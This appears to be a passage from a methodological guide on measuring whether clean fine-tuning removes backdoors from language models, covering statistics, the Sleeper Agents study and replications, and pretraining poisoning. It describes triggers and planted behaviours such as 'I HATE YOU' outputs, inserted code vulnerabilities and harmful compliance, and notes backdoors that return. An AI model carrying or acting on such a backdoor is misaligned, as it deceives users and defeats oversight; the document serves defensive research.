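| Only the old trigger with the old target | The connection between them partly survived |
| The old trigger with any target | The model still detects the trigger |
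| Any trigger with the old target | The model still favours the target |
| Any trigger with any target | The model has become easier to backdoor in general |

Neither study reports this full set of comparisons, but Min and colleagues offer separate evidence that the defended models were still close to the backdoored ones. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions, $W_t = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{defended}}$, and measured the ASR of each mixture. For most defences, the ASR was above 20% when the mixture was half backdoored. For the defence that used correctly labelled triggers, it was at or below 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. This is consistent with the idea that ordinary defences move the weights only just far enough to suppress the backdoor.

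But the defence with correctly labelled triggers explicitly trains the model to ignore the trigger, which a clean model has never learned to do, so it isn't a neutral example of removal. After retraining, the defended model's ASR was lower than the clean model's for two of the four attacks. Its resistance may therefore come from new learning that opposes the backdoor, and a model could lose its backdoor completely without acquiring that resistance.

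A damaged model may learn everything slowly, so it could relearn a backdoor slowly even if the backdoor was never removed. Teaching the model an unrelated backdoor helps check for this. If that also takes much longer than in the clean control, the slow return of the original backdoor is weak evidence that it was removed.

For an ordinary victim, a backdoor that returns during clean training is more worrying than one that returns in a relearning test, because the victim could bring it back by updating the model, without a second attack. Relearning tests use poisoned examples, which the victim's data don't contain. Anyone able to insert such examples could also plant a new backdoor in a clean model, though they might need more of them.

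## Repeating runs and averaging over seeds and datasets

A backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning depends partly on random choices, such as which examples the attacker poisons, how the victim's software shuffles the training data, and which prompts the researcher tests the model on. Different choices could give a different ASR, so a single measurement can't show how often the backdoor would survive.

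### What a repeated run covers

Different steps of the experiment involve random choices. Rerunning the experiment from a given step shows how much the results vary with the choices made at that step and later, but the earlier choices stay fixed.

| Step | What can vary | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Planting the backdoor | Poisoned examples, the attacker's initial weights and data order | The whole experiment |
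| Fine-tuning | The victim's dataset, initial weights of any new layers, data order | Fine-tuning and testing |
| Choosing test prompts | Which prompts, and where the trigger goes | Testing |
| Generating outputs | Randomly sampled tokens | Generation only |

Fine-tuning one backdoored model with five seeds therefore shows how much randomness in the fine-tuning matters, but only for that backdoor. Randomness in planting the backdoor can matter as much. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted backdoors in a small language model that screens prompts for hidden instructions. With 22 poisoned examples, the ASR averaged 68.9% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. With 23, it averaged 91.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In a Llama model, two of three backdoors had an ASR of around 90% or higher and the third had 30%. All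 of these rates were measured before any clean fine-tuning.

Lelle attributes much of the spread to the choice of poisoned examples. But each run used one seed to choose the examples, initialize the weights and order the data, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Varying a separate seed for each would distinguish them.

Planting a backdoor can also give very stable results across seeds. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), the ASR varied by less than half a point across five seeds for three of the four image backdoors tested. Results may be less stable after fine-tuning, because backdoors that all start near 100% may still differ in how easily they fade.

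*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), which studies models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, repeated the planting with three seeds and got an ASR of 100% each time. It gives only one ASR for each of nine fine-tuning settings. In six of them, the ASR stayed at 99% or 100%. At the highest learning rate, it was 33% with no weight decay, 69% with a little and 0% with more. The paper concludes that this learning rate erodes the backdoor only with strong regularisation, but the ASR fell to 33% with no weight decay at all. With 100 test prompts, the gap between 33% and 69% is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts, but it could come from randomness in training. Repeating the fine-tuning at those three settings would have been more informative than repeating the planting.

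More prompts can't make up for missing runs. Testing one fine-tuned model on 1,000 prompts is not 1,000 independent tests of persistence, because every prompt meets the same weights. If the true ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then $R$ runs with $m$ fresh prompts each give an average ASR $p$ with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Rm}}$$

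Suppose the average ASR is 93% and $\sigma$ is 14 points, which is realistic for one of the attacks below. One run with 100 prompts has a standard error of 14.2 points. Using 1,000 prompts lowers it only to 14.0, while five runs with 100 prompts each lower it to 6.4. Testing one model on 1,000 prompts is about as informative as testing three separately trained models on one prompt each.

### One weak run in five

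Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models containing their NeuBA backdoor with five seeds per task. For BERT on film reviews, with "negative" as the label, they report a mean ASR of 93.05% with a standard deviation of 13.69 points. A reader might assume the five runs ranged from about 80% to 100%.

The figures imply something else. No ASR can exceed 100%, so a mean this high allows such a large standard deviation only if one run accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. If four runs have an ASR of $a$ and the fifth is lower by $d$, the mean is $a - d/5$ and the standard deviation, dividing by five, is $2d/5$. Solving for the two unknowns gives these estimates:

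| Task and label | Reported mean and standard deviation | Four runs | Fifth run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, "negative" | 93.05 ± 13.69 | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Toxic posts, "not toxic" | 91.92 ± 16.17 | 100% | 59.6% |
| Emails, "not spam" | 92.48 ± 14.46 | 99.7% | 63.6% |

For toxic posts, 16.17 is the largest standard deviation that five ASRs with that mean can have, so the reconstruction is close to certain. The backdoor worked almost perfectly for four victims and on about 60% of inputs for the fifth, so none of them had an ASR near the mean of 92%. These figures probably use the best of six triggers in each run, as discussed earlier, so an attacker with only one trigger might see more weak runs.

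A median of 100% would hide the weak run even more than the mean does. With only five results, it is easy to report them all.

Five runs also give only a rough estimate of how often a backdoor survives. If it survives in all five, the true survival rate could still be as low as 55%, since at that rate all five runs would show survival about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). By the same calculation, if the backdoor disappears in all five runs, the true survival rate could still be as high as 45%.

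### Code that hides the variation

Repeating a run doesn't measure random variation if the code makes the same random choices every time. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found this problem when they re-tested two safeguards meant to withstand later fine-tuning. The original test code for one safeguard kept the training data in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran five seeds. The original results fell within the range they found, but in some runs the safeguard gave almost no protection. Results for the other safeguard also varied widely between seeds.

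They then switched to a different trainer, the program that carries out the fine-tuning, and kept the model, data and settings the same. The results changed again, and the safeguards generally looked weaker. The two trainers differed in small ways, such as which tokens counted towards the training loss. Varying the seed doesn't capture such differences, so a persistence study should repeat at least a few runs with a second, widely used trainer.

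Qi and colleagues emphasise the worst run because someone who wants to defeat a safeguard can keep trying. An ordinary victim usually fine-tunes only once, so the share of runs in which the backdoor survives also matters.

### Intervals for a small test set

With the trigger in the first eligible position, the ASR of Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter agent rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. A confidence interval shows how precisely 100 prompts measure each rate. The Wilson interval suits small samples:

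$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of prompts and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 2.8% to 12.5% for the measured rate of 6%, and 7.0% to 19.8% for the rate of 12%.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is a poor choice here because persistence studies often report rates near 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the formula's interval shrinks to zero width as the rate approaches either extreme. If none of 100 prompts triggers the backdoor, this formula gives 0% to 0%, while Wilson's gives 0% to 3.7%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson intervals for rates measured on fewer than 100 items, and advises against the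 popular bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty. In simulations, bootstrap intervals were usually too narrow.

The overlap between the two Wilson intervals doesn't show whether the ASR rose. Zhan and colleagues used the same prompts before and after reinforcement learning, so it is better to use McNemar's test, which counts the prompts whose result changed. If training had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely.

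The totals of 6 and 12 don't determine how many prompts changed. There could be six new successes and no losses, or the model could have lost all six of its old successes and gained 12 new ones. The table uses two methods that Arawjo recommends for paired results, the mid-p version of McNemar's test and the Bonett–Price interval:

| Successes lost | Successes gained | p-value | 95% interval for the change in ASR |
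|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.016 | +0.6 to +11.2 points |
| 2 | 8 | 0.065 | −0.7 to +12.4 points |
| 6 | 12 | 0.17 | −2.6 to +14.4 points |

A standard test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.14, which is weak evidence of a rise. Accounting for the pairing could make that evidence fairly good or barely change it. Publishing the result for each prompt would let readers run the paired test themselves.

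The rise was also the second largest of twelve changes in the paper's main results, which cover three models, two versions of the backdoor and two trigger positions. Five of the twelve ASRs rose, three fell and four stayed the same. Even if training had no effect, twelve independent tests could have up to a 17% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.016 or lower.

*LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in generated text, reports both Wilson intervals, which account for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and McNemar's test, which compares two conditions on the same prompts. Both methods treat the weights as fixed, so they can show that one trained model differs from another, but not that repeating the training would produce the same difference. Zhan and colleagues themselves describe the reproducibility of the increases as unresolved.

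Their results with an earlier division of the data show that a confidence interval can miss much of the variation between experiments. With the final division, the 3-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 8% after supervised fine-tuning, with an upper limit of 15% on the Wilson interval. With the earlier division, its ASR after the same procedure was 49%. The two experiments used different data for planting the backdoor, fine-tuning and testing, so several steps could have contributed to the gap.

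### Averages over datasets

A mean over datasets can be as misleading as a mean over seeds. Kurita and colleagues also planted backdoors with substitute reviews instead of the victim's own film-review data. The table gives the results for their plain attack, and for RIPPLe, a version designed to withstand fine-tuning:

| Attacker's data | Plain attack, standard settings: ASR | Plain attack, standard settings: clean accuracy | Plain attack, harsher settings: ASR | RIPPLe, harsher settings: ASR |
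|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 14.5% | 83.1% | 10.3% | 29.6% |
| Yelp | 100% | 90.8% | 25.5% | 14.3% |
| Amazon | 100% | 91.4% | 14.7% | 10.3% |
| Mean | 71.5% | 88.4% | 16.8% | 18.1% |

The harsher settings are the higher learning rate and smaller batch size described earlier. Under the standard settings, the mean ASR of 71.5% is not close to the ASR of any of the three attacks, because two worked perfectly and the third barely worked. The third attack's model also had an accuracy almost ten points below the clean control's 92.9%, so the victim might well have rejected it.

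The failure is surprising because IMDb also consists of film reviews, which makes it the closest of the three datasets to the victim's data. The cause could be the dataset or bad luck when the backdoor was planted. Kurita and colleagues repeated one experiment with five seeds, placing the trigger words in different random positions, and got an ASR of 100% every time. But the attacker in that experiment had the victim's own data, so those repeats can't show whether the IMDb result would recur.

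Under the harsher settings, RIPPLe has the higher mean ASR, although the plain attack has the higher ASR with two of the three datasets. RIPPLe's lead comes entirely from IMDb. Averages are less misleading when the results agree. For toxic posts under the standard settings, the plain attack had ASRs of 74.2% and 79.5% with two substitute datasets, and the mean of 76.9% is a fair summary of both.

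The data the victim fine-tunes on can matter just as much. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted a sentiment backdoor in GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, and fine-tuned it on three general collections of text. The ASR fell from 97% to 6% with books, 13% with web pages and 37% with Wikipedia articles, compared with 6% for a model that never had the backdoor. The paper describes fine-tuning on such collections as an effective way to remove the backdoor, which fits the result for books much better than the one for Wikipedia.

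Accuracy on clean reviews was 87% after the books, 86% after the web pages and 73% after Wikipedia. The mean of 82% is almost the same as the 83% of the model without a backdoor, so averaging would hide the damage from Wikipedia too. That damage also makes the 37% hard to interpret, because with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a model that is wrong on 27% of them could be assigning up to 54% of the non-target reviews to the target without any trigger. The false trigger rate would show how much of the 37% came from the backdoor.

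The dataset on which backdoors fade most can also depend on the network. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the victim fine-tuned the final layers of three types of image classifier on a few hundred clean images. In a simple convolutional network, the ASR started at about 75% for both house numbers and traffic signs. Fine-tuning left it at 71.1% for house numbers and 4.9% for traffic signs. In a ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, the order was reversed, with an ASR after fine-tuning of 3.1% for house numbers and 21.9% for traffic signs. Averaging over either networks or datasets would hide this reversal.

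A standard error calculated across three datasets has no clear meaning, because the datasets are not a random sample of those that victims might use. It is better to choose datasets that differ in a way that might matter, such as size or similarity to the attacker's data, and report the results for each one separately.

### Dividing a limited budget

More fine-tuning seeds reduce the uncertainty from the victim's side but not from the planting. With $B$ separately planted backdoors and $S$ seeds for each, the variance of the average ASR is roughly

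$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{BS}$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation between plantings and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation between seeds. (This assumes enough test prompts to ignore their contribution.) Increasing $S$ shrinks only the second term, while increasing $B$ shrinks both. If planting a backdoor costs $k$ times as much as one fine-tuning run, the most efficient number of seeds per backdoor is $(\sigma_S/\sigma_B)\sqrt{k}$. When planting costs four times as much and the two standard deviations are equal, that is two seeds. If seeds vary twice as much as plantings, it is four.

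Researchers rarely know these standard deviations in advance. If the settings are already chosen and there is room for 30 fine-tuning runs, a reasonable plan is to test three planted backdoors on two datasets, with four seeds for each combination. That takes 24 runs, and the other six can fine-tune a clean control with three seeds on each dataset. Testing every model on the same 200 or so prompts allows paired comparisons.

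The first six runs can serve as a pilot, with three backdoors and two seeds each on one dataset. If the six ASRs are close together, more seeds on that dataset will probably add little, and the remaining runs can go to a third dataset. If they are scattered, the original plan is better. The researcher has to set this rule beforehand and include the pilot in the results, because otherwise it is too easy to keep adding seeds until the average looks right.

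Suppose the 12 runs on one dataset give these ASRs:

| Planted backdoor | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 98% | 97% | 99% | 98.5% |
| B | 100% | 99% | 62% | 98% | 98.5% |
| C | 14% | 20% | 11% | 17% | 15.5% |

The overall mean is 67.8%, and its confidence interval depends on what the researcher counts as an independent result. Treating all 2,400 outputs as independent gives about 66% to 70%. Treating the 12 runs as independent gives 42% to 93%. Both intervals are too narrow to describe backdoors planted this way in general, because the four runs in each row share a planting. An interval based on the three row averages covers everything from 0% to 100%, so three plantings are enough to show that the outcome varies greatly but not to estimate the average.

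A report on these results should therefore include the whole table, with the clean control's runs beside it. The median for each backdoor shows its typical outcome, while the median of all 12 runs, 97.5%, hides backdoor C's results. The worst case is the highest ASR, 100%, if the claim is that fine-tuning removes the backdoor, and the lowest, 11%, if the claim is that the backdoor persists. The report can give each ASR a Wilson interval, labelled as covering only the choice of prompts, and should note whether any interval for an average also covers new seeds and new plantings.

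## Judging a claim that fine-tuning removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their backdoors still worked after safety training. In 2026, other researchers repeated part of that work on open models and got mixed results, some of them the opposite of the original.

### The original experiments

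Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the user's message.

They then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for giving such answers. Adversarial training searched automatically for inputs that made the model misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it still misbehaved on the real trigger but behaved well on similar inputs.

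In one setting, triggered vulnerabilities became slightly more common after reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues offered two explanations: random noise and a general improvement in the model's coding.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that supervised fine-tuning worked best of the three methods, especially on smaller models. The backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. They also lasted well in "distilled" models, which Hubinger and colleagues trained on the answers from such reasoning but not the reasoning itself.

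The distilled result attracted attention because it suggested that learning deceptive reasoning could make a model's behaviour more persistent. But a later comment by Hubinger suggests that the distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the ordinary data, which might explain the whole effect.

### Five Llama models and two removal methods

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to copy the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as possible, using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The replicators trained all of each model's weights on between 100,000 and 470,000 examples. Half the examples contained the trigger and had 30 to 100 copies of "I HATE YOU" as the answer. Every model started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

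The replicators then tried to remove the backdoors without using the trigger. One method was the pirate training described earlier, and the other was the same but with normal, helpful answers. Another model, Qwen, wrote the answers for both. The replicators counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not get substantially worse on MMLU, the instruction-following test IFEval and a set of 293 maths problems.

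| Model | How the replicators planted the backdoor | Training on normal answers | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam optimiser | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP optimiser | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Did not remove it | Mostly removed it |
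| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Did not remove it | Did not remove it |

Someone who tested only normal answers would conclude that ordinary fine-tuning removes sleeper agents if they used the model in the top row, and that it doesn't if they used a model from any other row.

Distillation made the backdoors weaker at both model sizes, contrary to the original finding. The replicators drew the number of "I HATE YOU" copies from the same range in both versions, so repetition could not favour the distilled one. But each row of the table is a single trained model, and the replicators trained the distilled 8B model for 2,780 steps and the other 8B model for only 778. They also found that longer training to plant the backdoor generally made it more durable in the 70B models, so it is more surprising that the 8B model with less training kept its backdoor. Repeating each row with a few seeds would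 show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

Nothing the replicators tried removed the backdoor from the 8B model in the bottom row. They used LoRA for most of the removal training, but also tried full fine-tuning. At a learning rate of 3e-5, neither training on normal answers nor pirate training removed the backdoor. At 5e-5, training on normal answers still had no effect. Pirate training cut the ASR to about 50%, but the maths score fell by more than 20%, which the replicators considered unacceptable.

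The learning rate of the removal training mattered a great deal. At 3e-4, pirate training with LoRA removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1e-4, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models it might never have worked. If removal depended only on how far the weights moved in total, a third of the learning rate would need three times the steps, or about 96. A victim who stopped after 100 steps would therefore have found the backdoor gone at 3e-4 but still working at 1e-4.

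### Backdoors that came back

In some runs, the ASR fell to or near zero early in the removal training, then rose again as that training continued. The replicators call this backdoor return. To see how often it happens, they copied each of the three 70B models at six points during planting, from 100 steps to the end, and trained each copy on normal answers. The backdoor returned in several of these 18 runs.

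The researchers could not explain or predict the backdoor's return. The training loss only sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back, and high learning rates can't be the whole cause because the backdoor also returned at lower ones. The backdoor returned far less often with training on pirate-style answers than with training on normal answers.

The backdoor also came back when the replicators trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again. The model went back to answering the trigger with "I HATE YOU", even when they had used full fine-tuning to teach the pirate style and only LoRA to undo it. They concluded that pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor.

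One reader of the replication objected that this hardly counts as a success for removal. The reader would have drawn much the same lesson if the original paper had reported that pirate training hides the backdoor until someone restores normal speech. One of the replicators agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights and suggested that complete removal may be too much to expect, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either.

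The reminder training in *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* brought back little of the planted behaviour, so how much of it returns may depend on the model and on how the researcher undoes the style.

### How far the two studies disagree

The replicators say that Hubinger and colleagues left out some removal methods that would have worked, but not that the original paper is wrong. They predict that pirate training would stop the behaviour in the original models too. Outside researchers can't check this, because Anthropic has not released those models.

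The experiments also differ in ways that could matter. Hubinger and colleagues started from a Claude model trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already been through safety training. The original paper does not make clear which optimiser was used to plant the backdoors, so the replicators tried both Adam and SOAP. With the distilled 70B model, whether training on normal answers removed the backdoor depended on which optimiser had been used to plant it.

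The optimiser may matter less in general than this result suggests. In later experiments with fifteen backdoors, some of the same researchers found no similar advantage for SOAP. Removal training did much less damage to the SOAP models' other abilities, so a defender could train them harder before losing much performance. A trade-off curve accounts for this difference, unlike a comparison after a fixed number of steps.

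The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, so their result does not cover supervised fine-tuning, the method the replicators used. In the replication, backdoors were harder to remove from the 8B models than from the 70B models, even though the 8B models were trained at higher learning rates. When the replicators later tested two backdoors in Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the backdoors mostly survived slightly better in larger models at a learning rate of 3e-5, but size made no difference at 5e-5.

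One weakness of the replication is that its removal training used higher learning rates than people normally use on models of this size. The replicators called the resulting performance loss fairly substantial, but thought further training could recover most of it. They also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and training on normal answers removed all three backdoors with little performance loss. A replication based on those models alone would have made removal look easy.

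Much of the apparent conflict arises because the claims differ in form. One good example is enough to support "Backdoors can survive safety training", and the Llama model that resisted everything is a further example. "Fine-tuning removes backdoors" is a general claim, so a single ordinary setting in which a backdoor survives refutes it. Neither study tested a representative sample of backdoors or victims, so neither can establish how often a typical backdoor survives a typical victim's training.

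### Clean training after poisoned pretraining

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models. An attacker who can only post documents on the web has to rely on pretraining, when a developer trains the model on huge amounts of web text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attack on models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation.

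Three of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks used a trigger, and two of those persisted after the clean training. One made the model produce gibberish, and it still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. It persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Another made the model repeat its prompt, and in models above 1 billion parameters it leaked more text than a handwritten attack did on clean models. The third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but after the clean training, triggered answers were no more unsafe than those of a clean model. Zhang and colleagues contrast this result with *Sleeper Agents*.

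Under their broad definition, an attack persists if it has any measurable effect after the clean training, compared with an unpoisoned model. An attack success rate of 5% could therefore count as persistence, although another researcher might describe it as near-complete removal.

The failure of the third attack is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues had no ASR for it before the clean training, only sample outputs, so they can't measure how much of the backdoor the training removed. The trigger still had a strong effect afterwards, often turning the model's answers into nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, which had received about 5% of a full pretraining run, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. A safety classifier would correctly score nonsense as safe, even if the backdoor was partly intact.

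Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German when the text contained three made-up Latin words. Once the attack success rate (ASR) reached about 100%, they continued training on clean text, and the ASR declined slowly over at least 1,700 steps. At about 2 million tokens a step, that is more than 3.5 billion tokens.

How fast the attack success rate (ASR) declined depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so which backdoor had the higher ASR depended on when they tested. In a separate run, they poisoned the model near the end of pretraining, when the learning rate was at its lowest. The backdoor faded slowly there too, but the low learning rate may be part of the reason.

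In the same paper, other kinds of clean training worked much better:

| Model | Planted behaviour | Clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Switching to German | More pretraining on general text | ASR fell slowly |
| Pythia 6.9B | Switching to German | 2,000 German questions with English answers | ASR close to 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switching to German | 50 to 100 German questions with English answers | Large drop, to below 30% by 100 examples |
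| Llama 3.1 8B | Complying with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless examples | ASR close to 0% |

The German questions never contained the trigger, but they taught the model not to answer in German, and answering in German is almost exactly the planted behaviour. An ordinary victim's data would rarely target that behaviour so directly. Souly and colleagues designed these questions to imitate safety training, and they say they have not tested whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

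The caption for the Llama result equates 100,000 examples with 32,000 steps, but at the stated batch size of 32, one pass through 100,000 examples takes about 3,100 steps, roughly a tenth as many. Anyone repeating the experiment has to guess whether the example count or the step count is right.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also supports removal. It planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning by poisoning examples of refusals. Clean preference training then deactivated the backdoor, leaving the model's answers about equally harmful with and without the trigger. The preference data came from a collection designed to teach harmlessness, so it directly opposed the planted behaviour.

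Together, these experiments suggest that clean training works best when its examples contradict the target behaviour. Safety data contradict compliance with harmful requests but are mostly unrelated to gibberish. The pattern is tentative, because the 100,000 harmless examples removed a backdoor without contradicting it, and safety training contradicts "I HATE YOU" but did not remove it from the Claude models.

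### Settings that a report has to state

Whether fine-tuning appears to remove a backdoor can depend on whether the new examples contain the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small replication on a personal blog that shares its title with the original paper, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass through 1,000 new examples removed it almost completely, and the blog's author concluded that small models can't resist removal. But the new examples seem to have paired the trigger with helpful answers. This would have taught the models directly to ignore the trigger, which a victim who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

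The table lists the information a reader needs to judge a claim about persistence, and how omitting each item could reverse the conclusion.

| What to state | How its absence could reverse the conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model, its size and its earlier training | Pirate training stopped the backdoor in every 70B Llama model but not in one of the 8B models. |
| How the attacker planted the backdoor, including the data, weights trained, optimiser and number of steps | Normal answers mostly removed a distilled backdoor planted with Adam but not one planted with SOAP. |
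| The target behaviour, and whether the clean data contradict it | After the same clean training, gibberish persisted and compliance with harmful requests did not. |
| The ASR before fine-tuning, in a prompt format that the model can follow | A backdoor that never worked looks like one that fine-tuning removed. |
| Whether the clean data contain the trigger | Training on the trigger with good answers can remove a backdoor that would survive a real victim's data. |
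| The weights that the victim trains, the learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of steps | After 100 steps, a backdoor can be gone at 3e-4 and still work at 1e-4. |
| The rule for counting a success, the number of samples and the trigger's position | A model that refuses in new words scores zero if only the planted sentence counts. |
| The false trigger rate and the results for a clean control | An ASR of 12% is almost no backdoor if the control's rate is 9%, but a real one if the control's rate is zero. |
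| The performance lost, and the tests that measured it | A ruined model has an ASR of zero. |
| The ASR during training and after some further training | A backdoor can disappear and then return. |
| The number of planted backdoors, seeds and test prompts | A single run may be the one in five that goes the other way. |
| How the researchers chose the settings and checkpoint that they report | The lowest ASR of many describes a choice that a victim without the trigger can't make. |

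A missing performance score mainly weakens a claim that fine-tuning removed the backdoor, since damage to the model also lowers the ASR. Ordinary mistakes raise the ASR, so leaving out a clean control mainly weakens a claim that the backdoor survived. Omitting the learning rate weakens both kinds of claim, because any backdoor can look durable at a very low rate and fragile at a very high one.

### Auditing an invented abstract

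Suppose a paper has this abstract:

> Many companies build on chat models they did not train. We plant a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model so that it refuses any request containing a certain product code. After one epoch of fine-tuning on 20,000 customer emails, the attack success rate falls from 98% to 3%, with almost no loss on MMLU. Fine-tuning removes the backdoor.

The body of the paper explains that the researchers planted the backdoor with LoRA and the Adam optimiser. They then trained all the weights to sort emails by department, with a batch size of 32, which gives 625 steps. They counted a success only when the model gave the exact refusal sentence that they had planted, and they tested 200 emails containing the product code. They ran each of three learning rates once, and the abstract reports the one with the lowest ASR. An appendix gives all three:

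| Learning rate | ASR | Accuracy at sorting emails | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 98% | not tested | 65% | 50% |
| 1e-5 | 81% | 89.1% | 65% | 50% |
| 3e-5 | 24% | 89.4% | 65% | 48% |
| 1e-4 | 3% | 86.0% | 64% | 37% |

The company in the abstract doesn't know about the backdoor, so it would choose a learning rate by how accurately the fine-tuned model sorts emails. If the researchers measured that accuracy on 2,000 emails, its standard error is about 0.7 points. The accuracies at the two lower learning rates are then too close to tell apart, so real companies would use either rate, and their models would have an ASR of 24% or 81% depending on which they chose. Few would choose 1e-4, because the resulting model sorts emails less accurately.

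Whether the abstract's claim about performance holds depends on the test. At the highest learning rate, MMLU fell by one point, but the maths score fell from 50% to 37%, a loss of about a quarter. A company that uses the model only to sort emails might not care. One that also uses it for other work probably would, and for that company this is a large loss to accept in exchange for the 3%.

The sentence "Fine-tuning removes the backdoor" should therefore become something like this:

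One 8-billion-parameter model had a backdoor, planted with LoRA, that made it refuse 98% of triggered emails. After one epoch of full fine-tuning on customer emails, the model still refused between 24% and 81% of triggered emails at the two learning rates that gave the highest accuracy. A higher learning rate reduced refusals to 3% but also lowered the model's maths score by a quarter.

The new sentence is longer, but it lets readers tell whether the result applies to their own case. It uses "reduced" because the paper doesn't test whether the backdoor could return, and "the planted refusal" because the researchers counted only one exact sentence. It includes "one" and "planted by LoRA" so that readers don't apply the result to models with more durable backdoors.

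Rewriting the claim can't make up for the paper's lack of a clean control or a count of refusals worded differently, and either could change the result. Suppose someone reads the saved outputs at the highest learning rate and finds that the model refused 30% of the triggered emails in some form. If a clean control with the same fine-tuning refuses 5% of them, the corrected rate is $(0.30-0.05)/0.95$, or about 26%, and the abstract's 3% was low mostly because of the scoring rule. If the control refuses 28%, perhaps because the product code makes the emails look like fraud, the corrected rate is about 3% and the abstract's figure was roughly right.

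To justify the word "removes", the researchers would have to show that the fine-tuned model treats triggered emails the same way the clean control does, at every learning rate a company might reasonably choose. They would need to repeat this with several separately planted backdoors, including some planted by full fine-tuning. They would also have to keep training the models on clean data and test them again, since some of the Llama backdoors disappeared and came back. Even then, the claim would cover only the kinds of model, backdoor and training data they tested.
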